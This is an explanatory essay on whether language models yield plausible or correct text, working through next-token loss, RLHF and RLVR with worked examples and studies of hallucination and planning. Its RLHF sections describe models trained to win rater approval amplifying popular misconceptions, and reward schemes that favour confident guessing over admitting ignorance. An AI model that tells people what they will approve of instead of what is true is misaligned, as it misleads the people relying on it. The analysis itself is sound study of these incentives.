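# Do language models produce plausible text or correct text? Next-token prediction, RLHF and RLVR

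## The claim and the training stages it describes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Critics often say that these systems produce plausible text, meaning text that resembles what people have already written, and that this text is correct only when the plausible answer happens to be the correct one. They first made this claim about networks trained in a single stage. Developers now add several more stages, and people disagree sharply about how much of the claim still applies.

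In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a 2019 model trained only on next-token prediction. GPT-2 continued the sentence without naming anyone, describing a president who was "the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year" and then won a seat in Congress in 1887. The phrasing would suit a political history textbook, but the facts are invented, and no American president resigned before Richard Nixon in 1974. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor and a letter from 1881. Claude, Anthropic's chat model, wrote a poem that began "In eighteen eighty, Rutherford B. Hayes", correctly naming the president.

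GPT-2 continued the question and Claude replied to it, but Claude is also a much larger and newer network, and Piper admits that she used a weak text predictor because her laptop could run it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reprints some output from GPT-3, which had also gone through only the first training stage but has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion in the largest GPT-2. Given an opening about a Russian mercenary group, GPT-3 continued in question-and-answer form. It correctly named Dmitry Utkin as the leader of the Wagner group, but gave him a seat in parliament that he never had. A large text predictor can therefore produce answers, but whether it does depends a good deal on what sort of document the prompt looks like.

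### The stages of training

Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The network takes a sequence of tokens and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities (or takes the most probable one), appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Drawing tokens at random like this is called sampling, and it works the same way in GPT-2 and the newest chat models.

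In pretraining, the network sees existing text, most of it from the web. Dalvi (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, uses the line "I do not like green eggs and ham". After "I" the right continuation is "do", after "I do" it is "not", and so on to the end. If the network gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss at that point is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p .$$

The loss on a token is 0 if the network gave it a probability of 1, about 0.69 if the probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average over the corpus is the next-token loss, which training lowers through a very large number of small adjustments to the network. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to what the author wrote next, whether or not the author was right. A network trained only in this way is a base model. Dalvi gives an example in which GPT-3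 might continue the prompt "Write an article about American football" with something like "and its influence on television in America", which extends the instruction instead of following it.

Instruction tuning comes next. Developers show the network prompts paired with good responses and usually compute the loss on the response alone. The loss is the same as before, but the text now comes from a collection in which instructions are followed and questions are answered. This collection can be tiny. Dalvi reports that FLAN, an early example, used about 250 million tokens on top of 2.49 trillion in pretraining, or about one token in ten thousand. Emily Bender, a computational linguist and prominent critic of these systems, notes in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that the companies hired people to write dialogues and possible answers. An instruction-tuned model is still fully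 a text predictor, but if the people who wrote the responses mostly knew their subjects, the likely continuation of a question will be right more often than it was on the open web.

Preference tuning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drops the idea of a correct next token. The model writes several responses to a prompt $x$, and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a score $r$. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, its loss is

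$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. The language model then generates whole responses $y$ of its own, and the training algorithm adjusts it to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{corpus text})\big].$$

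Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the instruction-tuned model gave to the response, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model under training gives it. The $\beta$ term is the KL penalty, which penalises moving the output distribution away from where it started. The $\gamma$ term is ordinary next-token prediction, included so that the model does not get worse at it. Dalvi grants that the KL penalty is arguably an indirect form of next-token prediction, since it ties the model to one that learned in that way. The score $r$ is different because it applies to a finished response and no existing text supplies the target. The score comes from a model of human judgement, so a true answer benefits to the extent that the raters recognised true answers and liked them.

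Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the language model's answers. Developers give the model problems whose answers can be checked this way, such as a sum with a known result, code that must pass a set of tests, or a formal proof that proof-checking software accepts or rejects. The model writes an attempt, often a long one, and the program scores it. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that passed more probable, without anyone having to show the model a worked solution. The model does well by passing the check, which is equivalent to being correct if the check is good.

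### Plausible text and correct text

Plausible text here means text to which a good predictor of the training corpus gives high probability in its context. Correct text makes true claims or solves the stated problem, however improbable it is in the corpus. Text can be both, as most sentences about well-known things are. *On Generative AI*, an introductory essay, gives the example "Humpty Dumpty sat on a", where "wall" is by far the most likely next word and also the correct one in the rhyme.

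Plausible text and correct text differ where the written record is wrong or out of date. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* tracks the height of a mountain across several generations of OpenAI models, which had learned both the current figure and an outdated one. If surveyors correct a height but ten years of web pages still carry the old number, a model that predicts those pages well will favour the old number, and the resulting sentence will be fluent, well attested and false. Adam Kalai and colleagues describe the general case by saying that pretraining optimises plausibility and not correctness.

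Plausible text need not resemble any particular passage in the training corpus. Even if nobody has ever written down the sum of a given pair of nine-digit numbers, a predictor that had learned the rule for addition from other sums would still give the correct total a high probability. People often treat "plausible" and "similar to the training text" as the same claim, but the evidence for each is different.

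### The parrot and its critics

Bender and colleagues define a language model by its training: it is a system that developers have trained to predict strings. Their argument starts from the view that a language pairs forms with meanings. The training data contain only the forms, so the model has no access to the meanings. Human readers supply those themselves, since they habitually picture a writer with beliefs and intentions behind any text, and the coherence they find is partly their own work. Hence the famous conclusion that a language model is "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by how the forms combine and not by what they mean: a stochastic parrot. ("Stochastic" has its statistical sense. *In defense of stochastic parrots* explains it with poker, where any one hand is random and many hands together follow a known distribution.)

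"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) discusses models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate nearly all the models people now use. It does not estimate how often such models are wrong. It is concerned with meaning, and with fluent text for which nobody is accountable. One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper also considers systems that steer a model towards certain topics or styles, and argues that steering does not amount to an intention to communicate, so instruction tuning alone would not have changed its conclusion. Its premise that training never included sharing thoughts with a listener is more open to challenge. RLHF adds readers' reactions, if only as rankings, and RLVR adds the results of running code. One can deny that either supplies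 meaning, but that requires a separate argument, which a 2021 paper could hardly have provided.

Bender's later statements go further. In a November 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, she told students that when the output is correct "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, and she compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock replies. If she meant the comparison literally, it is a prediction about accuracy that a test with a known guessing rate can settle. She may have meant only that nothing in the mechanism is directed at truth, which is compatible with a model being right 99 times in 100. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that these systems neither make mistakes nor answer questions. That is a proposal about which words to use for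 machines, so no test score could count for or against it.

Tyler Austin Harper's *What happens when people don't understand how AI works* (The Atlantic, 2025) is the best-known recent version of the claim. Harper worried about people who take chatbots for minds, and wrote that the models work by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another" rather than by thinking. He was writing about ChatGPT and its rivals, which had been through all the later training that the parrot paper did not cover.

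Piper replied that this is false of ChatGPT and called it "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely strictly false but reliably mislead. She argues partly from training, as above, and partly from her own use of the models. While she was writing, Claude found and installed GPT-2 on her computer within five minutes. In another window it was modifying a video game for her, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error, read it and fixed the error. She also points out that a chat model will write surprising, improbable text on request, and asks how a machine that produces likely text could do so. This last point is weaker than it looks, because probability depends on context and surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for something surprising.

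She herself describes these systems as identifying the response that will win the most approval from their creators. That description is much closer to how RLHF works, and it does not imply that the text is correct.

Piper wrote that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages of training. A commenter under her article replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning and hidden prompts shift the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information was already in the base model. Both could be right, since he is talking about what the network stores and she is talking about what it outputs. But "shifts the distribution" is too vague to settle much, because any change in a network that outputs probabilities shifts a distribution, whether it polishes the tone or raises the probability of the right answer from one in a million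 to near certainty. Dalvi compares language models to the chess program AlphaZero, which outputs a probability for each possible move. AlphaZero learned from the results of games it played, but the form of its output doesn't show that.

### Four claims in one sentence

Singal's *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid* quotes the researcher David Manheim's complaint that people keep repeating "stochastic parrot" without specifying an argument. "It only predicts the next token" has the same problem, because people use it to make at least four different claims.

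One is that the model emits one token at a time. Anybody can check this by looking at the software, and it holds for nearly all chat models. (Some diffusion models write many tokens in parallel, but few chatbots use them.) Very little follows from it. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

so one can break any distribution over whole texts into next-token steps, including the distribution of an oracle that writes nothing but truths. Nor does the output format show whether the network has worked out the end of a sentence before the beginning appears. For that, somebody has to look inside.

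Another claim, which can be checked against training records, is that developers trained the model to predict text. This is true of pretraining and instruction tuning, true of part of the RLHF objective, and false of the reward in RLVR. Practically all chat models that have had either kind of reward training were also trained to predict text, but none were trained only to do that. Even where the claim is true, what training rewarded is a separate question from what the trained network computes, which is Scott Alexander's point about levels. Dalvi compares the claim to calling human beings gene-copying machines.

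Most people care about the claim that the outputs are plausible, or similar to training text, and not correct. Evidence would support this claim if it showed that models repeat popular beliefs whenever those beliefs are false, that they become less accurate as the right answer becomes rarer in print, or that their correct answers are near copies of training text. Correct answers to new problems would count against it, especially where the most plausible answer is wrong. Correct answers to easy questions don't help settle the matter, because we would expect them whether or not the claim is true.

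The last view, the fencing view, is that RLHF and RLVR only restrict which of the base model's outputs appear and add no new ability. The commenter's remark about information is close to this view. Refusals fit it well, since Piper notes that developers train chat models to turn down some requests, and a refusal blocks text that the base model would have produced. But as a claim about all later training, the view has to be made more precise before anyone can test it. The final step of a standard network gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle output any string, including a proof that nobody has found yet. Taken literally, the view is therefore consistent with anything a trained model outputs.

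To test whether tuning only restricts a model to answers it could already produce, researchers sample $k$ attempts at each problem and record pass@k, the chance that at least one is correct. If the base model, given a few hundred attempts, solves everything the tuned model solves, that supports the claim. If the tuned model regularly solves problems on which the base model fails in thousands of attempts, that counts against it. With enough tries, a base model will get some short numerical answers right by luck, so the test is more informative when somebody also checks the working.

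## What next-token training rewards, in theory

The next-token loss does not measure whether the author was right. To see what it rewards, we can work out which network would have the lowest possible loss, and then ask how often its output would be correct.

### Matching the corpus

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ under the process that produced the corpus, and $\hat p(x)$ the probability that the network gives to the same text. By the chain rule, $\hat p(x)$ is the product of the network's next-token probabilities. The log of a product is a sum, so

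$$-\log\hat p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log\hat p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

The token losses in a text therefore add up to minus the log of the probability of the whole text, and training on single tokens is also training on entire documents. Now average over texts from the corpus. Adding and subtracting $\log p(x)$ splits the expected loss in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log\hat p(x)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log p(x)]}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)}.$$

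$H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, which is how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. No network can change it. The KL divergence measures how far the network's distribution is from the corpus's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore matches the corpus's distribution exactly and produces each false statement as often as it appears in the corpus.

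The divergence averages over texts that people do write, so it penalizes a model more for leaving out one of those texts than for inventing extra ones. If an otherwise perfect network puts 1% of its probability on strings nobody would write, its loss rises by about 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). If it instead gives a one-in-a-million chance to a continuation that really occurs 1% of the time, its loss rises by about 0.08 nats. The smaller penalty for inventing text leaves some room for made-up facts.

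Next-token steps can express any distribution over texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call this point the "chain-rule defence" in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, and they set it against the popular objection that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, and it approaches 100% as the text gets longer. This calculation assumes that only one response is acceptable and that no mistake can be repaired, which fits a long multiplication better than an essay. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that such a model still gives the right next token 99 times in 100, so a program that checked the output and backtracked could recover the full answer. They think the serious problem lies in training.

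### When most of the corpus is wrong

Take a question on which 70% of the answers in the corpus repeat a misconception and 30% give the truth. Treat the answer as a single choice. A predictor that gives the truth 99% has an expected loss of $0.7\times(-\log 0.01)+0.3\times(-\log 0.99)$, which comes to 3.23 nats. Other predictors do better:

| Probability on the misconception | Probability on the truth | Expected loss (nats) |
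|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 |
| 1% | 99% | 3.23 |

No predictor can have an average loss below 0.61, because that is the entropy of the answers. Next-token training would pull the truthful predictor down to 70/30, which is the critics' claim in its simplest form. But the predictor that almost always repeats the popular answer also has more than twice the minimum loss, and training would pull it towards 70/30 as well. To reach a low loss, the network has to learn both answers and their proportions.

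The 70/30 split holds only when the context gives no hint of who is writing. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, model a training set as the work of $k$ experts, each with a distribution $f_i(y\mid x)$ over outputs $y$ for an input $x$. The predictor with the lowest loss is then their plain average. They assume that each expert is equally likely to have handled any input, and they leave unequal weights to future work. In ordinary text the weights should shift with the context, according to Bayes' rule:

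$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\sum_i P(\text{source }i\mid x)\,f_i(y\mid x),\qquad P(\text{source }i\mid x)\propto P(\text{source }i)\,P(x\mid\text{source }i).$$

Suppose a fifth of the answers come from textbooks, which are right 98% of the time, and the rest come from sources that are right 13% of the time. Together, that gives the 30% above. If the question appears in a numbered exercise beneath a formal definition, and such wording is 20 times as common in textbooks as elsewhere, the odds that the source is a textbook rise from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of 83%. The probability of the true answer becomes $0.83\times0.98+0.17\times0.13$, or about 84%. If the wording is instead 20 times as common outside textbooks, the probability of the true answer is 14%.

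The network has the same parameters in all three cases, but it is mostly right in one and mostly wrong in the other two. Instruction tuning could raise accuracy in the same way, without adding any facts, by making every prompt look like the start of a careful reply, but it can't correct a misconception that also appears in textbooks.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In these examples, somebody in the corpus already had the right answer. But predicting a text can take more understanding than its author needed to write it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, gives the example of doctors recording the histories of patients with a new disease. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later runs a fever, and the doctor can write that down without understanding the disease. A predictor that has to predict the word "fever"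 does better with a working theory of how the disease progresses. The post credits the example to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on the risks of advanced AI.

Yudkowsky gives a starker example, a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its two factors. The page's author only has to pick primes and multiply them, but a predictor reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. If the primes have 500 digits each, a predictor that cannot factor the product loses more than 1,100 nats on the first prime of every line, while one that can loses almost nothing. The second prime then follows by division. If the primes came first, nobody could predict their digits, and predicting the product would take only multiplication.

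So the skill of the people who wrote the corpus does not limit what the loss rewards, but a network may not be able to learn everything the loss rewards. No publicly known method can factor a 1,000-digit product of two such primes in a practical amount of time, and a network learns nothing from a reward it never gets close to. The newsletter post argues that networks do develop a model of the world as their predictions improve. There is reason to expect this, because such a model would lower the loss, but that does not show that training finds one.

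The disease example also differs from the misconception because the next word depends on what happened to the patient. The disease determined whether the patient had a fever, and the doctor recorded it. In case histories, laboratory results and computer logs, predicting the text better usually means predicting what happened better, so plausible text and correct text are largely the same. They differ where the next word depends on an author's mistaken belief.

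### Mistakes that cancel

An ideal predictor also reproduces its writers' errors at the rate at which they make them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, it can never beat the best of them while it samples from its own distribution. Its average score $R$ is the mean of the experts' scores, and a mean cannot exceed its largest member:

$$R(\hat f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

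Lowering the temperature, a setting of the sampling program, shifts probability towards the options that were already most likely. Near zero, the program always takes the top one. Zhang and colleagues show that this amounts to a majority vote among the experts. The vote removes errors that people make independently but reinforces those they share. If 40% of people answer a question correctly and the other 60% scatter over thirty different wrong answers, ordinary sampling is right 40% of the time and the top choice is always right. In the misconception example, ordinary sampling gives the truth 30% of the time and the vote never does.

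They tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained three small networks, each with 50 million parameters, on records of online games written out as text. The training data contained no board positions, rules or player ratings. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, one from players up to 1300 and one from players up to 1500. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, higher than any player whose games they had learned from.

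Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network with the 1000 cut-off, Stockfish estimated the network's average chance of winning at 37.8% with ordinary temperature and 40.0% with temperature near zero, but in some positions the gain was over five percentage points. This fits the explanation, since weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

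The network with the 1500 cut-off did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player with random mistakes added. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 data than in the weaker sets. They also write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. Even so, the two successful networks only chose the most likely next characters, which shows that a model can write what people would most likely have written and still produce something better than what those people wrote.

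### Errors that survive a clean corpus

If the corpus contained no falsehoods, a predictor with exactly the right probabilities would never produce one. But training uses a finite sample. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ask how often a model must be wrong when that sample is error-free. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $\mathcal V$, which include all the training text, and errors, $\mathcal E$. The model's error rate is the total probability it puts on errors, $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(\mathcal E)$.

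They then use the language model as a classifier. Imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the pretraining distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$ and rejects it otherwise. With $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of the test it gets wrong and $\mathcal T$ for the set of texts it accepts, their Theorem 1 is

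$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\big|\hat p(\mathcal T)-p(\mathcal T)\big|.$$

If the classifier accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The error makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The classifier can also reject valid texts. If the model is calibrated in the sense that $\delta$ is small, it gives the rejected texts about as much total probability as the corpus does. Only a little of that probability can be on valid texts, because there are few of them and each rejected text gets at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the rest must be on errors. The term $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is an upper bound on the part that is on valid texts.

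If a person's birthday never appeared in training, one date is valid and 364 are errors, leaving aside the answer "I don't know". A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the valid date, which makes up half the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}=1/2$. Since it accepts nothing, $\delta=0$. The bound gives an error rate of at least $1-1/364$, and the model's true error rate is $1-1/365$.

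Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by some factor and rescaling everything to sum to one would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is exactly the slope of the loss as that factor varies, so $\delta$ is zero at a minimum of the loss if the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment. This is a weak kind of calibration that even a model giving every text the same probability would satisfy. They also write that a chat model should hallucinate less after further training and therefore be poorly calibrated, so the bound is not a general rule about finished products.

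### Facts that appear once

To get a number out of this, they consider arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so learning one birthday is no help with the next. Call a prompt a singleton if an answer to it appears exactly once in the $N$ training examples, and let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the number of singletons divided by $N$. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method ends with

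$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $|\mathcal E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$. Their illustration is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With 364 wrong dates, a billion training examples and $\delta=0$, the full formula gives about 19%. With 100,000 examples the third term is about 33%, larger than the 20% it is subtracted from, and the bound tells you nothing.

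The mathematics is about facts that the training data left out, not facts that appeared in it once. Those once-seen facts, or singletons, matter because they help estimate how much is missing. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of things seen once is roughly the chance that the next draw will be something new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the sample are singletons, the sample probably missed many more. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers that were never in the data. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were chosen after training finished, so the classifier can do no better than a coin toss on them. The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that nearly meets the bound. It memorises everything it has seen,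 including the singletons, and all its errors come from unseen prompts.

The model still makes errors even if "I don't know" counts as valid, however often it appears in the training data, because the abstentions in the corpus reflect when its writers declined to answer and are unrelated to which facts the sample missed. If a tenth of birthday questions in the corpus get "I don't know", the calibrated learner gives that reply to a tenth of the birthday questions it has never seen and makes up a date for the rest. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large and its next-token loss very high.

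Country capitals all appear many times in the training data, so $\mathrm{sr}=0$ and the right-hand side is zero or less. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors on capitals, though it doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In practice, models rarely get them wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to sums, because it assumes that answers are arbitrary and sums follow a rule.

The theory does not easily explain invented references to books and articles. Published works usually appear in many places, such as a publisher's site, an author's list of publications and other people's bibliographies, so few of them should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala noted this problem with their earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2026 paper suggests that the network is a poor way to store these facts. It gives a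 clearer example of a poor model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot tell whether "completely out of" came after "she" or "he", so it must be wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind".

### Tests of the once-seen rule

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 version of the bound by controlling how often facts repeat. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training went from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This gap between the two shares is consistent with the theorem because calibration also got worse. When they fine-tuned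 four small language models on invented biographies, the relation again held in the predicted direction, but the coefficients varied so much between models that they claim only the direction.

Miao and Kearns then made the models miscalibrated on purpose. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% in T5-Small, with little loss of accuracy on direct questions. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chat models, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. So making a model less calibrated can reduce hallucination, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the network. The article identifies its reviewers by initials and employer, and they are evidently Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem being tested. An independent test on a large pretrained model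 would be stronger evidence.

Some statements that don't appear in the training data are true. The 2023 theorem treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, and since falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, a model that makes unseen statements is then almost always wrong. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that in science some unseen statements are much more likely to be true than others. They add a frontier of candidate statements to the theory, each with a chance of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and show that the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. For example, a model makes one discovery per hallucination if every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, and one per nine hallucinations if every candidate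 has a 10% chance.

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given elements and properties. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test used materials that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. As they raised the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once, the models recovered more of the new formulas exactly. They found the same pattern in a similar task with DNA sequences. On unseen materials from the 2024 copy, both correct and false proposals increased. When they repeated the training set three or five times, calibration worsened as that share grew, and the gain in discoveries disappeared, as their theory predicts.

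In this experiment, "once" refers only to the fine-tuning data, and it counts combinations of elements instead of single facts. Both models had already been pretrained, so the experiment tests the theorem's general idea more than its exact statement. It does show a text predictor producing correct answers that were absent from its fine-tuning set and too recent for its pretraining. Because chemistry has patterns and birthdays don't, a guess beyond the data is sometimes right for materials but nearly always false for birthdays.

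### Correct prefixes and planning

Everything above applies to the network with the lowest loss, or one close to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan object that training may never produce such a network, even on an easy problem. In pretraining, the network predicts each token from the real text before it, whether or not the network would have produced that text itself. This is called teacher forcing.

The example is a graph shaped like a star, with $d$ arms extending from a centre. The network receives the centre, a goal at the end of one arm, and the connections in random order, and must write the path from the centre to the goal. This is easy if you work backwards, because only one route leads from the goal to the centre. If you write the path forwards, only the first step, choosing the arm, is hard. You can find each later point by looking up one connection from the point before it. The list of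 primes has the same structure, because finding one factor is hard and the division that follows is easy.

Teacher forcing reveals the correct arm in the input for every step after the first, so the network quickly learns the lookup and gets those steps right without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The network can then learn to search only from the first step, which gives it hardly any guidance. Finding the right arm takes several lookups in a row, and if one is wrong, the result is no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward partial progress.

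The researchers trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs. The networks fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the path only about $1/d$ of the time, the same rate as picking one of the $d$ arms at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end. Training the networks to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, raised accuracy sharply, and even networks trained from scratch could then solve the task. The researchers also hid the correct answer during training by putting dummy tokens in its place. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks could not fit even the training data.

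The chain-rule defence still holds, because a next-token predictor that solves the task exists and would have a lower expected loss on new graphs. However, the network fails to learn that solution from text in that order. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examines this diagnosis and notes that the dummy-token method did not work consistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that in use, when no correct prefix is available, the network gets the first decision wrong and then continues from that mistake.

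It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary language models. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to write resolutions that follow from the backstory without learning to plan the backstory in advance, and they say this would be hard to test. They also point to earlier results in which models could learn tasks with many steps once the training text spelled out the steps before the answer. The star task omits those steps. A model would learn more from a corpus in which people show their working before the answer than from one in which they state the answer first, even if both contain the same facts.

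## What training on rewards changes, in theory

In both RLHF and RLVR, the model writes whole responses and training raises the reward that they earn. Leaving aside the next-token term that some developers add, the aim for a prompt $x$ is to find the distribution $\pi$ over responses $y$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

As before, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before reward training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

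### The best possible tuned model

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites the objective in terms of $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so nothing beats $\pi^*$.

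Suppose the base model answers a question with a popular misconception 60% of the time, the truth 30% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. A reward model trained on human ratings scores these answers 1.0, 0.6 and 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by $e^{2}$, $e^{1.2}$ and $e^{0}$, or about 7.4, 3.3 and 1. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 80% for the misconception, 18% for the truth and 2% for "I don't know". If we replace the reward model with a checker that gives 1 to the true answer and 0 to the other two, the probability of the true answer rises from 30% to 76%.

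| | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Raters' rewards, $\beta=0.5$ | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Raters' rewards, $\beta=0.1$ | 99.1% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| Checker, $\beta=0.5$ | 21% | 76% | 3% |
| Checker, $\beta=0.1$ | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

This can happen even when the raters are not badly misinformed. Under the reward model's loss, a gap of 0.4 between two scores means that people preferred the higher-scoring answer in about 60% of comparisons. When $\beta$ is small, training turns a mild preference for the misconception into near certainty, much as low-temperature sampling almost always picks the most likely token. Because RLHF trains the model to win approval, its effect on accuracy depends on how well the raters judge what is true. If the raters knew the subject and the scores of the two substantive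 answers were swapped, the same training at $\beta=0.5$ would raise the true answer from 30% to 51%.

RLVR trains a model to pass the check. The checker in the example gives the misconception and "I don't know" the same reward, so training does not favour admitting ignorance over a wrong guess. The misconception stays six times as likely as "I don't know", as in the base model. If the checker deducted a point for wrong answers, training at $\beta=0.5$ would put the misconception at 3%, "I don't know" at 4% and the truth at 92%.

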